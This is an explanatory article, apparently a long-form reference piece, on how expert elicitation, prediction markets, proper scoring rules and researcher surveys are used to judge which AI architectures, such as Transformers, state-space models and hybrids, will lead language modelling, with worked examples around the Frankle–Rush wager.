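# Expert elicitation and structured debate for judging which AI research approaches will succeed

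## What it means to put a probability on a research approach

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting experts to state their beliefs as probabilities or ranges. In structured debate, people who disagree argue under rules they have accepted beforehand. Applied together to AI research, the two methods aim to turn disagreement over which research approach will produce the next large advance into numbers that people can check later.

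One such disagreement is about whether the Transformer will still lead language modelling on 1 January 2027. The Transformer is a neural-network design based on attention that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and it underlies most large language models. In May 2024 the public forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether Transformers will hold the best results on most language benchmarks on that date, and by late 2025 nineteen people had put the chance at 98%. Manifold has a play-money market on nearly the same claim, *Is attention all you need?*, which copies a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. Its traders at one point put the chance at 64%.

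Laboratories and funders have to choose between research approaches before they know which will succeed. Laboratories do this through hiring and computing budgets, and funders through grants. According to 虎嗅网's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), a Chinese news report, Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google in June 2026 to head architecture research at OpenAI, less than two years after Google had spent about $2.7 billion on a licensing and hiring deal to get Shazeer back. Muehlhauser (2015), an analyst for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubted that funders should try to predict which approach will succeed. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser argued that risk depends mostly on what machines can do and much less on how they do it. Muehlhauser added that capabilities are probably easier to forecast than the technical solutions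 that deliver them, because the economic incentives are tied to the capabilities.

Safety researchers still have a reason to care about the "how", because someone who monitors a model by reading its written reasoning has little to read if the model reasons in latent space, meaning in internal numbers instead of words. The start-up Pathway wants to replace the Transformer with models of this kind, a plan its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, discussed with Lorica in *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026).

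A *research approach* is a family of methods that people pursue to reach a stated goal. Examples include transformers, state-space models (which carry earlier text forward in a compressed running state), and symbolic reasoning with explicit rules. The definition includes a goal because an approach has no probability of success on its own. "State-space models, 30%" is meaningless unless we specify what they would succeed at, by when, and against which rivals. A *proponent* is a researcher who works on an approach or argues for it in public.

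A forecast also depends on what the forecaster assumes. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, sorted predictions about AI into timelines, scenarios, plans and general issues. Most claims for an approach are plans in their sense, of the form "if someone carries out this programme, it will reach the goal". That is a *conditional forecast*, a probability given that some other event happens, and it can differ greatly from the unconditional one. Suppose a new design has a 10% chance of getting a laboratory to pay for a full-scale training run, a 40% chance of beating the Transformer with that run, and no chance without it. Its unconditional chance is 4%, so a proponent who says 40% and a bettor who says 4% may agree about the design. One bettor in Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* backed the Transformer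 because they expected that laboratories would not spend so much on a new architecture.

### Scoring a stated probability

A forecaster has good *calibration* when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen: of everything the forecaster rated at 70%, about 70% should occur. The *Brier score* measures the error of each forecast. Take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the gap, and average over all n questions:

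$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. On the Transformer question, a forecast of 98% will score 0.0004 if the answer is yes and 0.96 if it is no, while a forecast of 64% will score 0.13 or 0.41.

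Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same person reports 90% or 50%, the expected score worsens to 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*, but it encourages honest reporting only among people who care about their score.

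A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while a second says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. Foster and Hart split the Brier score into the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far each stated probability lies from the frequency of the events that followed it, and the refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases given the same probability. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses the term "resolution" for what a forecaster gains by telling cases apart, and a constant forecast has zero resolution.

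Two forecasters can both be well calibrated, yet one can be much more useful to a research funder. Suppose ten of a hundred new designs will beat the incumbent. A forecaster who knows this base rate and gives every design a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09, which looks respectable. But these forecasts don't help a funder who can afford to back twenty designs choose which twenty. A second forecaster gives 40% to twenty designs, of which eight succeed, and 2.5% to the other eighty, of which two succeed. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and the Brier score improves only to 0.0675, but a funder who backs the twenty designs rated at 40% gets eight winners, compared with an expected two from picking twenty at random.

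A forecaster who sorts likely events from unlikely ones but gives them the wrong probabilities is easier to correct than one who sorts them badly. If events that a person rated at 70% have happened 40% of the time, we can treat their next 70% as 40%. Foster and Hart proved that a rule of this sort, which replaces each forecast with the average outcome of earlier events given the same probability, removes the calibration part of the error in the long run without making the sorting worse. But the rule needs earlier forecasts with known outcomes, and there are very few of these for research approaches.

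### Why this forecast is harder than most

Language processing relied mostly on handwritten rules until the 1980s, according to *A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025). Statistical methods followed, then neural networks, then the Transformer. That is three changes of approach in about forty years, though another historian could reasonably count two or six. Even twenty comparable cases would be weak evidence about a forecaster, because a perfectly calibrated one who gives 70% to each of twenty independent questions could see anywhere from ten to eighteen come true by chance.

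Feedback is also slow. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), an earlier version of the Transformer dispute, opened in July 2020 and stood at 94% among 66 forecasters shortly before it closed in December 2025. One answer took more than five years, so a researcher who took such questions one at a time would get seven or eight answers in a forty-year career.

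Meanwhile, the approaches are merging. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 59 releases from 14 model families and classified the attention design of 58. Hybrids, which combine different mechanisms in one model, made up none of the 6 releases from 2022–23, 9 of 25 from 2024–25 and 17 of 27 from the first nine months of 2026. They hand-picked the releases, and their "hybrid" label also covers models that only mix local with global attention, so the rise overstates how often developers have moved away from the Transformer. Some models have moved much further from it, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has three layers of a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet for every layer of full attention. Yet all eleven of the strong open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared keep some way of looking up individual earlier tokens,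 as attention does. Proponents of recurrence and of the Transformer could both claim Qwen as a success, since three-quarters of its layers are recurrent and the rest use full attention.

A forecast can also affect its own outcome. If a funder reads "4%" and declines to pay for the training run, the design is never tested, and the forecaster gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0016 without anyone learning whether the 40% was right. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings that teach false lessons "wicked", and retold the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward would soon develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease.

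High forecasts can work the same way in reverse. Muehlhauser cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that once AI became commercially useful, small improvements were worth large sums, which drew in more investment and paid for more improvements. Sakana AI (2026), a Tokyo company that looks for alternatives to the Transformer, complains that many researchers have an incentive to fix the current paradigm's faults from within. A conditional forecast ("if somebody pays for the run, will it win?") separates an approach's merit from its chance of being funded, but it can't be scored if nobody pays for the run.

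### When expert judgement is reliable

Daniel Kahneman, who studied the biases of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuitive skill of professionals such as firefighters, set out to map their disagreement in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) and ended up largely agreeing. They concluded that how far to trust an expert's intuition depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the expert has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler connect these conditions through feedback. Experts need immediate and accurate feedback to learn, and an unpredictable task cannot provide it.

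Armstrong and Sotala condensed this literature into a list of task properties that go with good or poor expert performance, and applied it to predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The only property they found clearly in the experts' favour was that people expect some errors. Choosing between approaches is a somewhat different task, and it comes out a little better:

| Experts tend to do well when | Forecasting which approach will lead |
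|---|---|
| what they judge holds still | The designs change while the forecast is open; in Tan and colleagues' inventory the MiniMax models changed course twice |
| they judge things, not behaviour | Both at once: the merit of a design, and what laboratories will pay for |
| they agree on what they are looking at | Often they do not, as with hybrids |
| the task repeats | A handful of times in a career |
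| feedback arrives | After years for the overall lead, after days for a small experiment |
| objective analysis is possible | In part, through benchmarks and small trial runs |
| the problem splits into parts | Yes, with effort |

The lower rows are more encouraging. Armstrong and Sotala advise experts to move their predictions toward the favourable side of the list by breaking the problem into parts and practising on related tasks that give feedback. A researcher who cannot foresee the leading design of 2030 may be quite good at predicting whether a change that helps a small model will also help one ten times larger. Armstrong and Sotala also separate *grind*, progress that follows from known work and money, from *insight*, which needs an idea nobody has had yet. People forecast grind tolerably well. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved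 when they wrote, and mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be solved. It therefore makes more sense to put a probability on an approach that needs only engineering and a larger budget than on one that still lacks its central idea.

The same 2012 paper is better known for its claim, based on an error, that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to mark experts actually recorded how each prediction had been reached, so the same person could appear on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake, but Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had already repeated the claim. The error does not affect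 the list of task properties, which rests on separate research. The list gives a reason to expect poor forecasts, but this is weaker evidence than measuring their accuracy.

### The proponent's dilemma

The people who know an approach best usually have a personal stake in it. Llion Jones, who helped invent the Transformer and has questioned in a public debate whether scaling it up will be enough, is now chief technology officer of Sakana AI. Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik build physics models on neural operators, a non-Transformer design. Investors offered the pair 35% of a new company, Project Prometheus, and joint pay of $1 million a year that would double after three months, according to 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Reuters. They turned it down and built their own company. Their refusal is decent evidence that they believe in their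 work, but no evidence that their probabilities are calibrated. Defenders of the Transformer also have salaries and shares at stake. Compared with these stakes, a proper score's average penalty of 0.04 for inflating 70% to 90% is a weak deterrent.

Researchers can also be biased without a financial stake, because people go into fields they expect to work. When Armstrong re-sorted the 2012 predictions for Grace's correction, 54% of the predictions by researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) were that it was 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but a panel of only proponents would probably have a similar bias. Authors who forecast how their own papers will fare do overrate their chances.

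Leaving the proponents out excludes the people who hold most of the knowledge needed to tell a promising design from a hopeless one. But their judgment can also be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, in which the founders of AI expected rapid progress, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the field. By every reasonable test available at the time, the founders deserved more trust, yet Dreyfus turned out to be right. Credentials were a poor guide in this case, but a single comparison, famous because of how it ended, hardly shows that outsiders forecast better.

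Foster and Hart's split of the Brier score suggests what to look for in each group's forecasts. Proponents may sort cases well but give them inflated probabilities, while a disinterested outsider using a base rate may give sound probabilities but be unable to sort the cases. A long forecasting record could be used to correct the proponents' probabilities arithmetically. Otherwise, the correction has to come from opponents who know the weak points and from reasons that others can inspect. Muehlhauser found such reasons scarce among forecasters of human-level AI. Even when Muehlhauser seemed to change someone's mind about part of an argument, the overall estimate rarely moved, which suggests that it had not depended on the stated argument.

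An exercise designed around these problems starts with a written question and a rule for settling it. The organisers recruit proponents of rival approaches and people with no stake, and privately ask each person for a probability and their reasons. The proponents then debate while the organisers look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change somebody's probability, and collect forecasts conditional on the answers. Everyone then gives a new probability, and the organisers combine these into one. When the question's deadline arrives, the organisers settle it and score each participant.

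## Wording the question so that it can be settled

To turn a claim like "state-space models will succeed" into a forecast, an organiser has to choose a goal, a deadline and a judge, say which designs count as state-space models, and decide whether those models can still count as successful if a rival approach also succeeds. Each choice can change the probability an honest expert gives.

The wording of the goal alone can change forecasts by decades. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers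 gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations should be about the same or earlier, but it was 69 years later. Respondents' answers also implied later dates when they were asked for the probability by a given year than when they were asked for the year matching a given probability. AI has advanced so much since then that the dates are outdated, but the gap between them is a reason to be careful when comparing forecasts of goals that sound alike.

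A question can be vague about the approach as well as the goal. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked survey respondents about "scaling up current AI approaches", which left each respondent to decide which approaches were current.

An organiser can write detailed rules for settling a question, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of forecasting surveys, does, or can let one person decide. In Manifold's market *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, which stood at 63% in September 2025, the creator picks the most capable model and then checks its design against a list of Transformer components. This rule will almost certainly produce an answer, but traders have to predict the creator's judgement as well as the technology.

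### Whether one approach's success excludes another's

Suppose the proponents of three approaches give their own approaches a 60%, 50% and 40% chance of success. If success means being the first to reach some goal, only one approach can succeed, so the probabilities should total at most 100%. These total 150%. No proponent has contradicted themselves, but together they are too optimistic by at least 50 percentage points, and by more if a fourth approach has a chance.

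If the question is whether each approach will reach the goal by 2030, the same three probabilities (60%, 50% and 40%) are coherent. They imply an average of 1.5 successes. The chance that at least one approach succeeds could be as low as 60%, if the two weaker ones succeed only when the strongest does, or as high as 100%. If the three outcomes are independent, it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 88%.

Scaling the forecasts for three approaches to total 100% makes sense only if exactly one of the three must win. If all three can work, forecasts of 60%, 50% and 40% can be reasonable even though they total 150%, and dividing them by 1.5 to get 40%, 33% and 27% makes them wrong. It is better to ask every participant about every approach, plus "something else", so that each person has to make their own numbers add up.

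### The terms of the Frankle–Rush wager

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet yes and Rush bet no.

Rush explained the choice to Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*. While preparing a talk on how Transformers had changed in five years, Rush had concluded that almost nothing in the core design was different. Meanwhile, a state-space model called S4 was doing well on some tasks, and Rush wanted to back the idea that a laboratory with a small budget could still develop something radically different. But Rush already expected to lose, because anyone who trains a very large model has to plan years ahead and will avoid major changes. Once engineers build hardware around the design that works, its rivals also become harder to explore. Rush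 described the wager as partly a bet on "the sociology of science".

Frankle has argued the other side in a Redpoint podcast interview, *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle on Why New Model Architectures* (2024). According to an automatic summary by TubeGraph, he thinks that good architectures take roughly a generation to find, and that newcomers to the field wrongly expect the next one soon.

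Rush took No out of optimism about science but predicted Yes on a podcast, so the two bettors may not have disagreed much in 2022 about what would happen. Organisers who want to know what a proponent believes should ask for a probability, because the side someone takes in a public bet can reflect what they hope for.

The sentence also doesn't list benchmarks or define "Transformer-like", and one trader on Manifold complained that the wager's page gave no further details. Another trader asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and reported that they count if the experts are Transformers. A third asked about hybrids such as Jamba, but neither bettor's answer appears there. When Potts asked about diffusion models, which produce their output by gradually removing noise, Rush was unsure and said he would "have to talk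 to Jonathan about whether that's true". The bettors in effect judge their own bet, and Potts joked that Rush could lose by being too generous.

### The hybrid problem

That unanswered question now applies to some of the strongest open models. Like Qwen3.8, they rely mostly on running-state layers, which process long documents efficiently, and keep a minority of attention layers for looking up individual tokens, the word fragments a model reads. The layer counts in the table come from Raschka's *Hybrid attention*, except those for Kimi K3, which come from Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026), and those for Qwen3.8, which come from SemiAnalysis's model listings. The table omits layers that do not move information between tokens.

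| Model | Running-state layers | Token-lookup layers | Lookup share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 36 | 12 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 48 | 16 | 25% |
| Kimi Linear | 20 | 7 | 26% |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 | 26% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 | 6 | 21% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 | 8 | 17% |
| Ling 2.5 | 7 for every 1 | | 13% |

Kimi K3 matters most for the wager. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model's weights in July 2026, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* put it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in November with the same 69 running-state layers but a different kind of attention in the other 24. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3-Flash, another open model, also mixes running-state and attention layers.

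Knowledgeable people disagree about what to call Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* calls it a "mixture-of-experts transformer". LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), written by engineers who had to make their software run the model, calls it "a new hybrid architecture" that breaks most of the assumptions such software makes. *Kimi K3*, a page on a personal website, says the model's "Kimi Delta Attention" is not attention at all and is closer to a recurrent network. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, treat hybrids and pure Transformers as separate classes and cite evidence that hybrids can do better.

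As with Qwen, both sides could claim K3, because the word "like" favours Frankle but most of the model's layers work in the way Rush was betting on. If closed models hold most of the records on 1 January, the bettors also may not know how those models are built, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the designs of their leading models.

### Why the forecasts differ

As of early December 2026, the wager is unsettled and has less than a month left. The forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold have differed widely.

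| When | Site | Chance of Yes | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% | 13 |
| During 2025 | Metaculus | 90% | 16 |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% | 126 |
| Late 2025 | Metaculus | 98% | 19 |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% | 129 |

Timing can't explain the gap, because Metaculus's 98% forecast came after one of Manifold's two forecasts, 56% and 64%, and before the other. The difference in headline wording can't explain it either. Metaculus asked about "transformer models" and Manifold about a "Transformer-like model", which is easier to satisfy and so should have the higher probability.

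Uncertainty about the ruling is a more plausible explanation. For example, a trader might give Yes a 98% chance if hybrids count as Transformer-like and a 20% chance if they do not, and think it 56% likely that the bettors will count them. The trader's overall probability of Yes would then be 0.56 × 0.98 + 0.44 × 0.20, or about 64%. These inputs are invented, but they show how a trader could be nearly certain about the technology and still pay only 64.

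Other markets on the same site loosely fit this explanation. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, the rise of hybrids does not count as a loss of dominance. Traders put the chance of a loss at 16% in February 2026 and 15% in April, so in April they gave the Transformer an 85% chance of staying dominant, over a longer period and in a wider field than the wager covers. In Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, a significant fusion of a Transformer with other components does count as a new architecture, provided that the model is also much better in an important respect. Traders put the chance of such an advancement at 46% in August 2025. The Transformer looks safer where hybrids count in its favour, but only six people had traded in one of these markets and three in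 the other.

The small number of forecasters probably matters on both sites. Metaculus's 98% came from nineteen people, and it conflicts with another forecast there. In October 2024, Metaculus users gave Transformer-derived designs an 85% chance of still leading in December 2025, and gave Transformers a 72% chance of leading in January 2027. By late 2025, the forecasts were 94% for the earlier date and 98% for the later one. The later date should have had the lower probability, as it did in 2024, unless people expected the Transformer to lose its lead and then regain it. The questions are not identical, but "Transformer-derived" is if anything the broader term. I would not read much into the difference between 94% and 98%, but both are far above 64%.

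Manifold's crowd was larger but traded little. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the market's total volume rose from about 23,000 to 25,000 units of play money, an increase of about twice the 1,000 units the site gives each new user. Eight months of news about AI architectures could therefore affect the price only through this small amount of betting. One trader sold a No position, arguing that researchers were giving up the search for new architectures in favour of better reinforcement learning.

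Play money alone doesn't move prices towards the middle. Manifold's similar market for 2026 stood at 97% in December 2025, though with only weeks left. Its rules were also much clearer. A result too close to call meant Yes, and No required a design at least as different from the Transformer as the Transformer is from recurrent networks. Play money does weaken the incentive to correct a bad price. Anyone who bought Yes at 64% in April 2026 and turned out to be right would gain 56% by January. With real money and clear rules, a return like that should attract people who believe the chance is 98%. Most likely, unclear rules caused the gap and weak incentives allowed it to persist, but these few prices aren't enough to separate the two effects. Running the question on both sites with an explicit clause about hybrids would separate them.

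### Defining the Transformer by what its layers do

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has the kind of definition that the wager lacks. A model counts as a Transformer if attention layers do most of its "inter-token information mixing", the process by which one part of the input influences another. Linear attention counts as attention, but recurrence, convolution and state-space operations do not. A hybrid counts as a Transformer if attention accounts for more than half of the mixing, measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. If public information is not enough to settle the question, it is resolved using the developer's own description of the model.

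Nemotron 3 Nano is an easy case if its layers are of similar size: 6 attention layers against 23 state-space layers make it something other than a Transformer. Kimi K3 is much harder, because linear attention and recurrence can be the same calculation. In attention, the model gives each token *s* a key *k* and a value *v*, and the current token *t* a query *q*. It weights each earlier value by how well its key matches the query. The simplest linear version uses the raw match as the weight, so the output is

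$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s\,(k_s^{\top} q_t) = \Big(\sum_{s \le t} v_s k_s^{\top}\Big) q_t = S_t q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The left-hand side uses every earlier token, as attention does. The right-hand side keeps one fixed-size table, *S*, and updates it at each token, as a recurrent network does. Both give the same output. Kimi's layers add learned controls over how quickly the table fades and how strongly each new value changes it, but they belong to this family. If these layers are classed as linear attention, all 93 of K3's layers count as attention and K3 is a Transformer, but if they are classed as recurrence, only about a quarter count and it is not. The fallback doesn't help much either, since a developer who calls the model a "hybrid" has chosen neither label.

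The market's price was 51% in one snapshot from February 2026 and 44% in a later one that month. Those figures mix a forecast about technology with a guess about how the creator will classify designs like K3. They also don't measure how likely AGI is to arrive, because the market cancels all bets if AGI has not arrived by 2049.

An organiser could avoid most of this by dropping the word "Transformer" from the outcomes and offering these four instead: every mixing layer uses softmax attention (the standard kind, which looks up individual tokens), some do, none do, or the developer has not disclosed the design. These outcomes exclude one another and cover every case, so each participant's probabilities must sum to 100%. Scoring would not have to wait for proponents to agree on what to call the winning design.

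### Funding conditions and stages

A forecast conditional on funding needs equally careful wording. A condition such as "if a laboratory trains it at full scale" should specify an amount of computing and a deadline, and the rules should cancel the forecast if nobody pays for the run.

A forecast of whether a design will win if it is trained at full scale may still mislead a funder. Suppose one new design in four is sound. A sound design has an 80% chance of winning if trained at full scale, and any other has a 20% chance. Laboratories look at early results before they pay for a full-scale run, and fund 80% of the sound designs and 20% of the rest. Of the designs they fund, 54% win. But a funder who picked a design at random and paid for the run would succeed only 35% of the time. The laboratories' rate is higher because they use early results to choose designs that are more likely to be sound.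 A funder who wants to know what its own money would achieve has to ask about a run that goes ahead regardless of early results. It can settle such questions fairly by choosing some of the designs it funds by lottery.

Splitting success into stages gives earlier feedback. A new design might first have to beat a matched Transformer at small scale, then keep its advantage in a large model, and then be adopted by a leading laboratory. If an expert gives these steps 50%, 40% and 30%, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%. The small-scale step can be settled within months if somebody builds the right comparison. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes a 7-billion-parameter hybrid that is almost identical to the earlier Olmo 3 model except for its architecture. Without such a close match, a win may have little to do with the approach. Ling 2.5's developers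 report 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 on long inputs, but Raschka points out that this figure measures the whole system, not the new attention mechanism alone.

An approach that passes one test may fail another. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* reports that one team found linear attention worked well on ordinary prompts but was inaccurate on reasoning and multi-turn conversations. The small-scale question should therefore specify the tasks on which the approach will be tested.

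Multiplying the stage probabilities is valid only if each one after the first is conditional on success at the earlier stages. Suppose, as before, that one in four designs is sound, and that a sound design passes each of the three stages 80% of the time while any other passes 20% of the time. Across all designs, each stage has a 35% pass rate. Multiplying the three 35% rates gives about 4%, but the true chance of passing all three stages is 13%, because a design that passes the small-scale test is more likely to be sound. The correct factors are 35%, 54% and 71%. An expert who treats the stages as independent would put a promising approach's chance of success at about a third of its true value.

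A chain of stages also covers only one route to success. In 2022, a forecaster might have multiplied the chances that a state-space model would beat the Transformer, scale up and replace it. That estimate would have left out the possibility of combining state-space layers and attention in the same model, as Nvidia later did in Nemotron.

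## Surveys that asked which approach would lead to human-level AI

A survey is the simplest way to ask experts which approach will succeed. The organiser sends many people the same list of approaches and counts their answers. Respondents don't hear one another's reasons and often aren't asked for their own. Three surveys, from 2009, 2012–13 and 2025, asked AI researchers this kind of question about human-level AI.

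### What the respondents chose

The earliest of these surveys took place in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for people working directly towards AGI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported the answers of 21 participants, including six doctoral students and a patent attorney. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the options for the software behind the first AGIs included seven single techniques: neural networks, evolutionary learning, probability theory, logic that handles uncertainty, mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamics, and a large store of hand-entered knowledge. The eighth option was an "integrative design" that combined several paradigms.

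Probability theory had more supporters than any other single technique, but no technique had strong support from more than a few people. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), confirms that most participants wanted to integrate several approaches. When participants were asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year for AGI research, their predicted dates moved by only a few years. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and several thought that so much money would slow the field down.

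Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed far more people, inviting 549 in 2012 and 2013 and receiving 170 replies. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options. The table shows twelve of the options.

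| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated architectures for cognition | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
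| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets (diagrams of probabilistic dependence) | 2.6% |

The 2.6% figure for Bayesian nets is probably a mistake. Each of the other sixteen percentages corresponds to a whole number of people out of 169, but 2.6% does not, since four people would be 2.4% and five would be 3.0%. Forty-four people would be 26.0%, so a misplaced decimal point may have moved Bayesian nets from eleventh place to last. The survey's results page on the PT-AI website gives the same 2.6%.

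The most recent of the three surveys accompanied a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). It had 475 respondents, two-thirds of them academics. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) adds that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough. Of the respondents who estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% put it at 50% or more.

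AAAI let respondents choose their topics, so these percentages describe different groups of people. Slightly over 55% of the 475 respondents, about 261 people, answered the questions on reasoning. About 161 of them, a third of all respondents, said that human-level reasoning must be at least half symbolic. Nobody knows what the people who skipped the topic think. The Decoder nevertheless attributed the 161 respondents' view to "over 60 percent of researchers", and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* attributed a similar one to most of the members AAAI asked.

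The 76% is also a share of only those who answered the question. If its response rate matched that of the reasoning questions, the sceptics about scaling make up about 42% of the 475. If the rate was only 31%, as it was for the questions on embodied AI (robots and other systems with a body), they make up about 24%.

### Why a share of ticks is not a probability

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 39.6% of respondents ticked neural networks. This doesn't mean neural networks have a 40% chance of success. Respondents ticked between four and five of the 17 options on average, so the shares add up to 474%. Dividing every share by 4.74 would bring the total to 100%, but the results still wouldn't be probabilities, because someone who ticked ten options would count ten times as much as someone who ticked one.

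A tick shows only that a respondent's belief in an approach passed some threshold of their own. Suppose respondent *i* gives approach *a* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>(a)* and ticks it if this is above a personal threshold *t<sub>i</sub>*. The share of ticks and the average probability among *N* respondents are then

$$\text{share}(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[p_i(a)>t_i\big], \qquad \bar p(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(a)$$

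where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. If everybody gives neural networks a 30% chance and ticks anything above 20%, the share is 100%. If everybody ticks only what is above 40%, the share is zero. The average probability is 30% in both cases.

Müller and Bostrom's list also mixes techniques with resources such as data and hardware. Today's language models are neural networks trained on large datasets with fast hardware, so a respondent who foresaw them exactly would have ticked three boxes. The published totals are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 35.5% of respondents having ticked all three. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymised answers online, so someone could work out the exact share.

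Some respondents seem to have contradicted themselves. About 30 ticked the option that no method will ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence. But when Müller and Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 10% chance of such a machine existing, only two people chose "never", so almost all of the roughly 30 must have named a year or left the question blank.

Müller and Bostrom put little weight on this part of their survey, calling the particular options "not of much significance". They asked about approaches first partly so that respondents would think about what the goal would involve before naming dates. They also wanted to know whether people who favoured a given approach expected earlier or later dates, and found no relevant correlation. This fits Muehlhauser's experience that people's predicted dates barely moved when they changed their minds about part of an argument.

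AAAI's question about scaling has a similar problem, because one person may call a 5% chance unlikely and another may call a 25% chance unlikely. If the 76% who doubted scaling all meant 5% and everyone else meant 60%, the average probability would be 18%. If the doubters meant 25% and everyone else meant 75%, it would be 37%. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem by asking for numerical probabilities.

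The question about symbolic techniques asked for a percentage without defining what it was a percentage of. Half of a system could mean half of its code, its computing time or its reasoning steps. Respondents also could not choose a figure between 25% and 50%, so anyone who thought that a third would be enough had to round. In total, 38.2% chose 25% or less and 61.8% chose 50% or more. If those who chose 50% had rounded down instead, the headline figure would have been 24.8% rather than 61.8%. Respondents may also have understood "symbolic" loosely, since only 23.7% said that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

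### Comparing the answers with AI in December 2026

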